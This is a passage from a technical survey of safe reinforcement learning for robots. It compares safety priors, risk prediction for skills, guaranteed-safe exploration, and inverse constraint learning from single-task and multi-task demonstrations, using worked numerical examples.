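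In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) found that a prior trained only on safe actions can assign high likelihood to unsafe ones. Such a prior has no examples of what to avoid, and generative models often handle unfamiliar inputs badly, sometimes rating them as more likely than their own training data. When they scored held-out recordings with PARROT, it gave many unsafe actions a high likelihood. In their tasks, a robot arm had to lift an object out of a box without touching the box. A movement that scrapes the side may differ only slightly from a clean one, so a model trained only on clean movements can easily rate both as likely.

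### Correcting the prior with unsafe examples

SAFER adds unsafe recordings to the training data and lowers their likelihood. It maximises

log p(a_safe | s, c) − w · log p(a_unsafe | s, c) − KL(q(c | recent states) ‖ p(c))

The weight w sets how much unsafe examples count. The safety variable c is a short vector that a second network, q, infers from the last few camera images. It can include information missing from the current image, such as the position of a hidden obstacle. The KL term measures how far the inferred distribution of c is from a simple default distribution.

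Slack and colleagues derive this objective from a limit on how often unsafe actions may have high probability. The derivation gives a valid lower bound with a penalty on p(a_unsafe), but they replace that probability with its logarithm for numerical stability. The resulting objective is no longer a lower bound, because it can grow without limit as p(a_unsafe) approaches zero. They had to clip the training updates and freeze the unsafe term when it began to diverge.

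The researchers created 40 box-and-object tasks, recorded a scripted controller with added noise, and labelled each step for safety and success. They then trained new policies for 50,000 steps on six of the harder tasks. It is unclear from their description whether the recordings excluded those six. The policies received a reward for success but no safety signal, so any safe behaviour had to come from the prior. Each cell in the table below gives the success rate in per cent, followed by the number of violations.

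| Task | No prior | PARROT, safe data only | SAFER's design, safe data only | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 2,045 | 0.0 / 6,332 | 5.0 / 5,929 | 21.0 / 610 |
| 2 | 0.0 / 876 | 12.8 / 307 | 24.2 / 1,576 | 87.4 / 51 |
| 3 | 0.0 / 1,055 | 25.7 / 13 | 27.0 / 1,039 | 89.3 / 10 |
| 4 | 0.0 / 2,736 | 16.1 / 541 | 0.7 / 5,056 | 28.1 / 455 |
| 5 | 0.0 / 2,188 | 33.9 / 2,414 | 7.3 / 2,796 | 54.4 / 1,707 |
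| 6 | 2.3 / 756 | 6.3 / 932 | 12.0 / 2,085 | 83.3 / 7 |

In three of the six tasks, PARROT led to more violations than having no prior at all. This may be partly because an arm without a prior rarely reaches the box and so has few chances to touch it. The last two columns give a more informative comparison, in which SAFER's design without unsafe examples caused more violations than the full method in every task, usually several times as many. In tasks 3 and 4, however, the difference in violations between SAFER and PARROT was much smaller than the variation between runs.

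Unsafe examples help only if the training treats them as unsafe. When Slack and colleagues simply added unsafe steps from successful recordings to PARROT's training data, success fell and violations rose. Without the safety variable, SAFER succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time on the two tasks they tested.

SAFER also limits z to a range around zero, where the more likely actions tend to lie. Slack and colleagues chose the range so that at most 15 per cent of the recorded actions inside it were unsafe. A much tighter range reduced violations, but the robot could no longer explore enough to solve the task. Slack and colleagues report no such limit for the other methods, so the limit may account for some of SAFER's advantage.

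### Predicting the risk of a whole skill

*Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) presents Safe Skill Planning, which keeps skills separate from the estimate of their risk. One network compresses each recorded sequence of ten actions into a skill, which is a vector of ten numbers, and another turns skills back into actions. A risk predictor estimates the probability that using a given skill in a given state will lead to a violation.

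The recordings show which skills led to a violation within ten steps, and these become the positive examples. The other skills are not necessarily safe, since a robot may be off balance after ten steps and fall on the twelfth. Zhang and Guo therefore leave them unlabelled and use positive-unlabelled learning, which estimates how many dangerous cases the unlabelled data contain. With P for the positive examples and U for the unlabelled ones, the predictor minimises

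κ · L₁(P) + max(0, L₀(U) − κ · L₀(P))

L₁ is the average error when the correct answer is "dangerous", L₀ is the average error when it is "safe", and κ is the estimated share of dangerous cases. Suppose κ is 0.1, L₀(U) is 0.30 and L₀(P) is 2.0. The formula subtracts κL₀(P) = 0.20 from L₀(U) as the error from hidden dangerous cases, which leaves 0.10 as the error on safe ones.

This correction assumes that the hidden dangerous cases resemble the known ones. Here they differ by construction, because the known cases fail within ten steps and the hidden ones fail later. The predictor may therefore still underestimate danger that develops slowly, much as a heavily discounted safety critic does.

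In the online task, the planner draws 512 skills from the current policy's distribution and keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk. It fits a new distribution to those 64 and draws again, repeating this six times before it picks a skill for the robot to carry out. The search minimises only risk, so reward affects the choice only through the policy that supplies the starting distribution. Each new outcome, including each violation, then becomes training data for the risk predictor.

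Zhang and Guo tested the method on four simulated robots that had to move without falling over or hitting their heads on the ground. They scored each method by dividing its average reward per step by its total violations over a million steps. Their method scored highest on three robots: 173.7 against 147.0 for the next best on Cheetah, 8.9 against 7.1 on Hopper, and 0.72 against 0.71 on Humanoid. The Humanoid margin is too small to mean much, with only three runs per method. On Ant, the method of Thomas and colleagues, which penalises failures that a model predicts, beat theirs by 28.7 to 23.5.

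Doubling the reward raises the ratio as much as halving the violations, so a higher ratio alone does not show which of the two improved. On Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, violations were similar to those of the nearest competitor, so most of the gain came from reward. In tests on Ant and Hopper, replacing the repeated search with a single round of sampling reduced performance, and removing the risk predictor reduced it further. The experiments show that recorded failures can make learning more efficient, but they do not test transfer to a clearly different task, because the recordings and the online task involved the same kind of robot and failure.

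### What data each method needs

SaGui needs no recordings, but it needs a source environment where unsafe actions do no harm while the guide is being trained. It also needs a cost signal in the target task to trigger the guide and adjust β. One guide can serve many target tasks with different goals, so its training doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

SAFER needs the most labelling, with about a million recorded steps marked for both safety and success, but it needs no safety signal in the target task. This is useful where violations are hard to detect automatically. It also means the prior cannot be adjusted during training on a new task that involves a new kind of danger. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to use where no unsafe recordings exist and nobody can simulate them.

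Safe Skill Planning can start with a smaller set of recordings with few violations. Its predictor keeps learning in the target task, but only by observing which skills lead to violations there.

### When the target task needs unfamiliar behaviour

Singh and colleagues tested this case by training PARROT only on recordings of grasping and then applying it to tasks that required the robot to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Success stayed close to zero, probably because the gripper never opened in the recordings. A prior trained on picking and placing worked well for grasping, since its training data included every movement the task required.

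PARROT can in principle produce any action because its flow is invertible, but some actions may be very hard to reach in practice. For example, if a flow maps z to a motor command of 0.1z, a command of 1 requires a z of 10. Fewer than one in 10²² draws from a standard normal distribution have a magnitude above 10, so a policy that starts by sampling from that distribution will not find the command by chance.

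In *APC-RL*, Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork (2026) found the same problem in a simple maze. They trained PARROT on routes to one of four goals, then tested it on the others. Its success rate was still zero after 1.5 million steps. Their method adds a second policy that learns without the prior, and chooses whichever of the two has the higher expected reward. This method reached 100 per cent success after about half a million steps, faster than learning from scratch.

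That solution is riskier when the prior exists for safety, because a policy without the prior also lacks its caution, and choosing by expected reward does not favor the safer policy. SAFER instead limits z, which makes some actions impossible, including safe ones that a new task might require. Safe Skill Planning is similarly restricted, because ten numbers cannot represent every sequence of ten multi-joint movements, and the decoder has learned only the patterns in its recordings.

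SaGui gives the student more freedom. The student chooses actions directly, and the pressure to imitate the guide fades as the student becomes safe, so it can learn behaviour that the guide never used. The danger is that the student may reach a situation that the guide never encountered in the source task, where the guide may take control but be unable to return the student to safety.

### Whether a guarantee survives the transfer

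SaGui's guarantee covers the guide but not the student or the mixture of student and guide that collects the training data. The evidence that this mixture is safe comes from the three navigation tasks.

Slack and colleagues prove that some range of z contains only safe actions. The proof assumes that every state has a safe action and that the trained prior rates every safe action as much more likely than every unsafe one. The second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Their proof sketch also treats likely actions as those with a small z, although likelihood also depends on the flow's stretching factor. The range they used permits up to 15 per cent unsafe actions, or 7,500 in 50,000 steps. The trained policies committed far fewer violations, which the guarantee does not explain. Zhang and Guo offer no formal guarantee. *SafeAdapt* (2026) certifies policies adapted to changed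 dynamics, but only for their safety on the source task.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger guarantee for the target task. Its method, SOOPER, hands control to a cautious policy before the cost budget runs out. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and the cautious policy then takes over. Ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the robot has used 4, the learner may act when the estimate is 5, but the cautious policy takes control when it is 7. The estimate is higher where the learned model of the dynamics is uncertain, so unfamiliar situations trigger the handover sooner.

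Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is already safe under every version of the dynamics that the designers consider plausible, and that the true dynamics are among them. If the real robot differs from the simulator by more than the designers allowed for, the guarantee no longer applies. The practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several neural networks, which may not exactly meet the proof's requirements.

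SOOPER stayed within its limits in five tasks where the dynamics differed between source and target. Wendl and colleagues also transferred a policy from a simulator to a small physical race car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the car earned roughly twice the original policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

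## Inferring a constraint from demonstrations of one task

Most of the methods so far need someone to supply a cost signal or label failures. For some constraints nobody can write down a cost signal, but experts who obey the constraint can demonstrate the task. Inverse constraint learning infers what is forbidden from these demonstrations. Designers can then impose the inferred constraint on an agent with a different goal or body.

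### What a detour reveals

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with an agent that can reach its goal by either of two bridges. The agent gets more reward the sooner it arrives, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the simulator has no lion, so an agent trained in the simulator would learn to take that bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. Anyone who knows the reward function can see that the expert accepted less reward, and can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without knowing about the lion.

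A small grid example shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose a robot loses one point per move, and walls leave only two routes to the goal, one of 4 moves and one of 6. Researchers usually assume that an expert chooses each route with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the route's total reward, so the expert mostly picks the better route but sometimes doesn't. The short route then has a weight of e⁻⁴ and the long one e⁻⁶, so an expert with no constraint takes the short route 88 per cent of the time. Three demonstrations in a row on the long route have a probability of 0.12³, or about 0.0017. If a cell on the short route is forbidden, the long route is the only one left, so the same demonstrations have a probability of 1, which makes them nearly 600 times as likely as they would be without the constraint.

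The short route has three cells between start and goal, and forbidding any one of them explains the demonstrations equally well. Forbidding a cell that lies on neither route changes none of the probabilities, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about it. The inference also depends on having the right reward. If the expert took the longer route because it had a better view, the method would forbid a harmless route. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, which is why most methods take the reward as given and infer only the constraint.

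Knowing the reward also makes it possible to infer constraints without recorded unsafe examples, which the skill prior SAFER needed. Constraint inference can treat higher-reward trajectories that the expert did not take as examples of what to avoid. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) continues this line of work, learning collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

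### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the grid argument into an algorithm. For a set D of N demonstrated routes ξ and a candidate constraint C, they compute

P(D | C) = (1/Z(C)ᴺ) · ∏ e^R(ξ) · 1[C allows ξ]

Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all routes that C allows, and the last factor is 1 for an allowed route and 0 otherwise. Each prohibition can shrink Z(C) and so make the remaining routes more probable, but a prohibition that rules out even one demonstration makes the product zero. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from routes that no expert demonstrated.

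Taken literally, this rule forbids everything the expert did not do. Scobee and Sastry avoid that by adding one prohibition at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature of the environment. For each candidate that appears in no demonstration, the algorithm calculates the share of an unconstrained agent's routes that would involve it at least once. It forbids the candidate with the largest share, then recalculates. It stops when the next prohibition would bring the predicted routes closer to the demonstrated ones by less than a set threshold. This search may miss the best combination of prohibitions, but they prove that after two rounds it has removed at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair would remove, and that this figure stays above about 63 per cent however many rounds follow.

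In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, the agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. With 100 demonstrations, the prohibitions the algorithm found were all real, but it missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, and demonstrations can only reveal prohibitions on things the expert would otherwise do. If the inferred constraint were carried over to a task with its goal in the upper left, it would permit a move that the true constraint forbids.

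The share of false prohibitions fell with more demonstrations and rose with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraint closely reproduced the demonstrated behaviour, but many of its prohibitions were false. A good match in the source task is therefore weak evidence that the constraint is right.

Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. They had already learned the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and marked three free ones. The missed cells did no harm in this task, because avoiding the marked cells already made people unlikely to reach them, but someone who avoided only the marked cells might walk into the missed ones when crossing the room in another direction.

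With so little data, a designer may prefer a constraint that is too strict to one that is too loose. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and aims for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. With only a few demonstrations, the constraint is very strict and the policy gets little reward. As more arrive, the method can relax the constraint at the same confidence level. It can also alert the user when there are too few demonstrations to reach the reward they want.

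### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Checking every state and action one by one is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles and speeds. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of prohibitions with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. Its training alternates between two steps. An agent first learns the best policy it can under the current constraint, using the Lagrangian method with a cost of 1 − ζ and a limit just above zero. The network then changes its parameters θ in the direction

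average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's routes − average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's routes

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. This raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes but the expert does not.

Suppose the small grid had a third route of 5 moves. In the first round the agent takes the 4-move route, and the network learns to forbid it because the expert never used it. In the second round the agent takes the 5-move route, and the network learns to forbid that too. In the third it takes the expert's 6-move route, the two averages match, and the network stops changing. The method only has to find the routes that a reward-seeking agent would try next, rather than list every possible route.

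To keep the network from forbidding too much, a penalty for values of ζ below 1 favours the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. Training reuses each set of agent routes for several network updates to save time. To keep the network from changing erratically, it reweights the routes as the constraint changes and stops the updates when the routes no longer represent the agent well. Removing either the reweighting or the early stop made the results worse.

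### From an ant to other robots

In the main tests, a simulated four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "cheetah" earned reward for covering distance. Running backwards was easier for both, so Anwar and colleagues forbade every position with x below −3. They compared their method with two alternatives. One was a classifier trained once to tell the expert's behaviour from that of an unconstrained agent. The other adapted GAIL, an imitation-learning method, by adding log ζ to the known reward. Their method and the GAIL version both matched the expert in these source tasks, while the classifier did much worse.

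They then transferred the ant's constraint to two other robots: an ant with two of its four legs disabled, and a point robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. The point robot has no legs, so for this test they retrained the constraint using only the ant's x and y coordinates.

With the constraint from the main method, both robots performed as well as an expert. With either alternative, they never violated the true constraint but earned less than an agent that ignored it, even though that agent's episodes ended at the first violation and it lost all later reward. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the alternatives forbade too many states and actions. A classifier that separates expert from learner can pick up any difference between them, including places where the expert had no reason to go. All three methods would have looked equally good on violation counts alone,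 and results on the source task had not distinguished the GAIL version from the main one.

The test was fairly easy because the constraint was a straight line across the floor and a position means the same thing for every robot. For the point robot, the researchers also chose which inputs the constraint could depend on. The robots' different dynamics mattered little here, but dynamics can matter a great deal. Qadri and colleagues found that such methods recover something close to the demonstrator's unsafe set, which depends on its dynamics, instead of the failure set.

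### Separating the task from the constraint

The method of Anwar and colleagues requires the expert's exact reward. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) relaxes this requirement. In its method, transferable constraint learning, the designer specifies only the features that the task reward may depend on, such as the positions of a tray and its goal.

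The method first uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function r that would explain the demonstrations. This reward combines the task and the constraint. The method then searches for the task reward r_p, built only from the permitted features, whose policy comes closest to the expert's behaviour. The remainder, r_c = r − r_p, becomes the constraint. Fitting r_p as closely as possible to the expert's behaviour is meant to keep the task's goals out of r_c.

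In a new task, −r_c acts as a cost. Its limit is the highest cost in the demonstrations, so nothing the expert did counts as a violation. The agent receives a new task reward and learns a new Lagrange multiplier.

Jang and colleagues simulated a task in which a tray had to carry an object without tilting it more than 15 degrees. They inferred the constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested it in 6,000 settings with three kinds of object, two of them new. Their method succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of cases. They report that it outperformed the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72 per cent. Several methods performed about equally well when the start and goal positions resembled those in the demonstrations, but their success rates dropped sharply with the new objects.

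Jang and colleagues looked for the cause in 100 simple reaching tasks, where they knew the true task reward. The constraints inferred by the other methods correlated strongly with that reward, which means they still contained part of the old goal. The remainder inferred by Jang and colleagues' method had a correlation near zero. Their method also had the lowest violation rates when an agent had to keep a set distance from a wall or press firmly enough on a curved surface, with new curves in each test.

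They then tried the tray task on a physical robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with the bar, the arm learned to carry a T-shaped object without large tilts. In a separate test, it moved a ball along a new curved wall, using a constraint and policy learned in simulation. The tests showed only feasibility, and no success rates were reported. The "expert" for the tray task was a policy trained for six hours with a hand-written constraint.

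The method requires the designer to judge which features belong to the task, rather than to know the reward exactly, and its results depend heavily on that judgement. If the task features for the tray had included the object's angle, the task part could have absorbed the preference for keeping the object upright, leaving little of the constraint in the remainder.

### Whether a penalty can replace a constraint

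The remainder that Jang and colleagues extract starts out as an ordinary term in a reward function. This raises the question of whether researchers need to model constraints separately at all. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for inference they don't. They start from the full problem, which is to solve

max over c, max over λ, min over π, of  J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

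Here π_E is the expert's policy and J is the expected total of the modified reward. The goal is to find a cost c and multiplier λ under which no other policy does better than the expert's. If the permitted cost functions include every positive multiple of each one, the search over λ is redundant, because a multiplier of 5 on a cost of 0.6 gives the same penalty as a learned cost of 3 with no multiplier. Removing that search leaves ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which has one fewer nested training loop.

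Hugessen and colleagues experimented with five simulated robots, mostly with limits on how far the robot could move in one direction. The simplified method, with some additions to stabilise training, earned more reward before the first violation than an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method, and had a lower violation rate on three of four summary measures. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that the two implementations also used different algorithms to train the policy, and that results varied widely between runs. All of these tests used the task in which the constraint had been learned.

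Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a learned penalty may fail in a new task. In their example, an agent on a grid two cells wide and five high must reach a goal worth 10, and the direct way passes through a forbidden cell. The discount factor is 0.7. A penalty of 3 on that cell is enough to explain an expert who goes around it:

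| Goal reward | Value of going through the forbidden cell | Value of going around it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 × 7 − 3 = 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.7 × 14 − 3 = 6.8 | 4.8 |

When the goal reward doubles, the agent goes through the forbidden cell, and the penalty would have to be at least 5 to keep it out. Yue and colleagues also made some moves in the new task random, which lowers the value of the detour to about 4.0, but the larger reward alone is enough to reverse the choice. A hard constraint with a limit of zero rules out the cell whatever the goal is worth.

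They prove that under a hard constraint, the inferred cost keeps an agent from every state-action pair that, in both tasks, is forbidden and offers more reward than the expert's choice. The guarantee doesn't cover dangers that offered the source expert no extra reward, as with the diagonal move in the 9-by-9 grid. It also fails when the cost limit is above zero, because an agent can then visit some costly states. The inferred cost still transfers better than a penalty, because changes in reward don't alter it.

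Yue and colleagues confirmed the difference on four small grids. They raised the goal reward from 1 to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent. Agents with the old penalties entered forbidden cells in the new tasks, while agents with the inferred constraints learned to avoid them. In the source task, the penalties were quicker to learn than the constraints. Ignoring other constants, the theoretical limits on the number of samples needed differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 for γ = 0.7 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

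The same thing happened in a driving simulator. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learned penalties from cars turning left and right at a junction and applied them to a car going straight on. Violations became substantially more frequent, which they attribute to the penalties no longer being the right size. Cars trained with penalties usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered their reward, but they broke the rules that conflicted with the reward, such as speed limits and safe distances.

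Lindner and colleagues also show that a penalty can fail even without transfer when the cost limit is above zero. Suppose that in the earlier example the limit is 10, the short route costs 20 and the detour costs nothing. An expert who wants as much reward as the limit allows takes each route half the time. A penalty can reproduce this only by making the two routes equal in value, but then always taking the short route is just as good, at twice the permitted cost. If the short route is worth 5 more than the detour to one expert and 10 more to another, the penalty must be 5 for the first and 10 for the second, so no single penalty explains both. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise argues that safety can be learned as part of the reward, but that efficient transfer to new tasks requires modelling it explicitly.

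Hugessen and colleagues proposed a way to handle the scaling problem. Their method learns the same function as the longer method, up to a constant factor, so a designer can remove that function from the old reward and impose it as a constraint in the new task, with a newly trained multiplier. In the grid example, the multiplier would rise until the penalty of 3 became at least 5. Yue and colleagues carried the penalties over unchanged in their tests, so their results are not evidence against this proposal. The results do show that designers should not simply add a learned penalty to the next task's reward.

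The reply works only if two conditions hold. First, the learned function must only penalize, because a function that also rewarded following the expert's path would carry over part of the old task. Hugessen and colleagues therefore push its values to be positive in general and close to zero wherever the expert went. Second, the designer must choose a limit for the new task. A limit of exactly zero is impractical because a neural network assigns a small cost even to safe actions. With any other limit, the unknown constant factor matters, since doubling every cost has the same effect as halving the limit.

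Jang and colleagues offer a way to set that limit, which is to use the highest cost in the demonstrations, because that cost scales with the function. Their tray results also come closest to testing the proposal, since they learned the constraint as part of a reward and then trained a new multiplier for each new task. But the new tasks changed the objects and positions and kept the same form of reward, so they did not test whether the constraint holds when breaking it brings much more reward.

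## Inferring a shared constraint from many tasks

A household robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or clearing the table. An expert obeys the same rule in both jobs, but different parts of the rule matter in each. Several methods therefore pool demonstrations from tasks with different rewards but the same constraint.

### What a second task adds

In the earlier grid example, a ban on any one of the three cells along the short route (A, B or C) explained the expert's detour. If a second expert with a different goal walks through A and C, the forbidden cell must be B. A second task can also reveal a ban that the first one doesn't test. For instance, an expert with a goal in the upper left would have had to work around the diagonal ban that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed, and the detour would have been evidence of the ban.

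Without such evidence, constraint inference tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, trace this partly to the learner's random exploration. Suppose the learner spends 2 per cent of its steps in a harmless cell that the expert never enters. Forbidding that cell helps separate the learner from the expert, and no expert visit counts against it. The same holds for every other reachable cell off the expert's path. The resulting constraint fits the source task well but would block much of the behaviour needed under a new reward. Anwar and colleagues penalise prohibitions, which keeps their number down but adds no information about which untaken actions are harmless.

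One task can be enough if the designer already knows what kind of rule to look for. Kim and colleagues specified that a simulated ant's constraint was a linear function of its speed, and could then learn the speed limit from demonstrations of a single task. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, used one safe route over hilly ground to recover the steepest slope a robot could drive on without slipping. Unlike a list of forbidden places, a slope limit also applies to other hills. Even when the form of the constraint is known, the estimate depends on the quality of the demonstration. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* used one demonstration per robot to locate a boundary at x = −3. The estimate was −2.98 for a simulated cheetah but −2.05 for an ant, whose demonstration fitted the conditions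 for optimal behaviour less well, so the ant's learned constraint forbids almost a full unit of safe ground.

### One constraint for every expert

Kim and colleagues set up a game between one constraint c and K learners, one for each task. The learner in task i has a known reward rⁱ, a policy πⁱ and demonstrations from an expert π_Eⁱ. The game is

max over c, min over π¹…πᴷ, max over λ¹…λᴷ ≥ 0, of  Σᵢ [J(π_Eⁱ, rⁱ − λⁱc) − J(πⁱ, rⁱ − λⁱc)]

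where J is the expected total, as before. Training alternates between two steps. Each learner first finds the best policy for its own reward that satisfies the current constraint. The algorithm then pools the behaviour of all the learners and all the experts, and looks for the constraint that penalises the learners most relative to the experts. It considers only constraints that every expert satisfies.

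Suppose a learner repeatedly passes through a cell that the expert in its task avoids. With a single task, the algorithm can easily explain the difference by forbidding the cell. If experts in three other tasks pass through the cell, they would violate that constraint, so the algorithm has to find another explanation.

Each task has its own multiplier λⁱ, so all the experts obey the same constraint c and only its weight differs between tasks. This avoids the problem that Lindner and colleagues found with a single shared penalty.

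The experts must be safe but need not be optimal. In single-task tests, Kim and colleagues added random noise to the ant experts' actions. The algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the policy it trained earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

### Two conditions for generalising to a new reward

The first condition is having enough different experts to determine the constraint. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it uses each state-action pair. Its total cost is the sum of each frequency times the cost of that pair, so all policies whose total cost equals the limit lie on one flat surface. In two dimensions that surface is a line, and two points determine it. With |S| states and |A| actions, Kim and colleagues need |S||A| points, each from a different expert. A grid with 81 cells and four moves would require 324 experts,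 and a robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many state-action pairs.

The experts must also be optimal, the constraint must reduce the reward each one earns, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. The lemma's formal condition is even stricter, requiring every expert to use every reachable state-action pair at least occasionally. An expert who obeys an absolute ban never uses the forbidden pairs, so the lemma suits a limit on average cost better than a rule such as "never enter this room". Kim and colleagues call their assumptions quite strong. They also argue that a designer doesn't need to recover the constraint fully, since it only has to be right where some reward would lead the agent to go.

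The second condition is statistical. It assumes that tasks arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and it aims for good results on average over that distribution. If ε is the permitted error per step, the proof gives a sufficient number of tasks of about

K ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / ε²

where N is the number of candidate constraints and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidates, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an error of 0.1, the formula asks for about 2,100 tasks. Halving the error to 0.05 quadruples that to about 8,500. The number of candidates matters much less: a million of them, at the original error, would require about 3,500 tasks.

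With enough tasks, the agent's true cost in an episode of T steps exceeds the experts' by at most 3εT on average, plus a term that shrinks with further training. Its reward falls short of theirs by at most 2εT on average. Costs in this analysis lie between −1 and 1 per step. For an error ε of 0.1 and episodes of 100 steps, the bound still allows an excess cost of 30, even with 2,100 tasks.

A constraint can also look safe on average across tasks but be dangerous in one of them. If one kitchen job in 200 is carving meat, a constraint that permits every kind of cut barely changes the average. The guarantee does not cover jobs from outside the distribution. The theorem also assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that the experts' true cost averages no more than zero. The second assumption lets Kim and colleagues set the cost limit in a new task to zero.

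### Ten goals in one maze

Kim and colleagues tested the method in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. They changed the maze so that the robot could walk through walls at a cost of 1 per step. Ten tasks shared the same walls and two starting positions on the left, but each had a different goal in the rightmost column. The learner knew the rewards and had expert demonstrations for all ten tasks, and had to infer where the walls were without entering the true maze. A planner chose waypoints on a 10-by-10 grid and separately trained controllers moved the robot between them, so the experiment tested route choice much more than walking.

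A constraint learned from one task contained spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately, one from each task, and combining them did not help. Taking the maximum at each point keeps the spurious walls from all ten constraints, and averaging also failed to reproduce the maze. One network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze's walls.

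The policies matched the experts' reward and violations within one round of training, but the map of the walls took longer to become accurate. The experiment supports the claim that several tasks identify a constraint better than one does. An accurate map should help an agent reach an eleventh goal, but Kim and colleagues report no test on a held-out task, so the experiment doesn't measure how safely an agent would behave under a new reward. Ten tasks are also far too few for the statistical guarantee to be useful. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) has since adopted the game to learn control barrier functions, which keep a controller inside a safe region.

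Demonstrations from several kinds of expert can still leave safe states unvisited, and an algorithm may mistake those states for forbidden ones. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated two kinds of traveller crossing a small grid. One preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but both avoided water. The algorithm received a shuffled mixture of their routes and had to infer each preference as well as the shared constraint. It correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also forbade dry tiles that neither traveller had visited. Over 50 runs, about 13 per cent of the tiles it forbade were harmless, only slightly below the figure of about 14 per cent when it allowed for a single preference.

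Both travellers had the same start and the same goal, so neither had a reason to enter large parts of the grid. In AntMaze the goals were in different places, so the experts had to use different corridors. Task variety helps constraint inference when it sends experts through areas that the other experts did not test.

### Listing only what must be forbidden

Some behaviour will remain untested however many tasks a designer collects, and a method has to treat it as either allowed or forbidden. Chou and colleagues certify that certain states are forbidden and leave the rest open. As in single-task inference, they reason that if a path is better by the expert's own objective, such as path length, and the expert did not take it, it must break the constraint. The designer therefore has to know both the objective and the dynamics.

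The method divides the space into cells and marks each one 0 for safe or 1 for forbidden. The values along a demonstrated path must add up to 0, and those along a path that scores better on the task's objective but that the expert did not take must add up to at least 1. To test a cell, the program marks it as safe and searches for an assignment of the other cells that fits all the paths. If none exists, the cell must be forbidden.

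Chou and colleagues illustrate this on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible constraints. Four demonstrations cut these to 256 if the program uses only the cells that the experts visited. Adding the paths that outperform the demonstrations leaves 3, which differ only in two cells. No such path passes through one of these cells without the other, so at least one must be forbidden, but nothing shows which. Both are in fact forbidden, and the guaranteed list contains neither.

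Larger gaps are unavoidable, because the method can identify a state as forbidden only when every other state on the better-scoring path is known to be safe. The forbidden state must therefore lie within one step of safe ground. Chou and colleagues prove that the method can certify only an outer band of the forbidden region, no wider than the longest possible step. For a forbidden square 4 m across and a robot that moves at most 0.5 m per step, the method can never certify the inner 3 m square, which is 56 per cent of the area.

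Leaving the middle uncertified does no harm with this robot, which cannot get there without first landing in the outer band. Gaps in the band are more serious, because an agent that used the transferred constraint to avoid only certified states could enter through them if a new task gave it a reason to. In the experiments, the method could not certify states beside long straight edges, because no shorter path had just one point there. Chou and colleagues describe the certified region as a significant underestimate.

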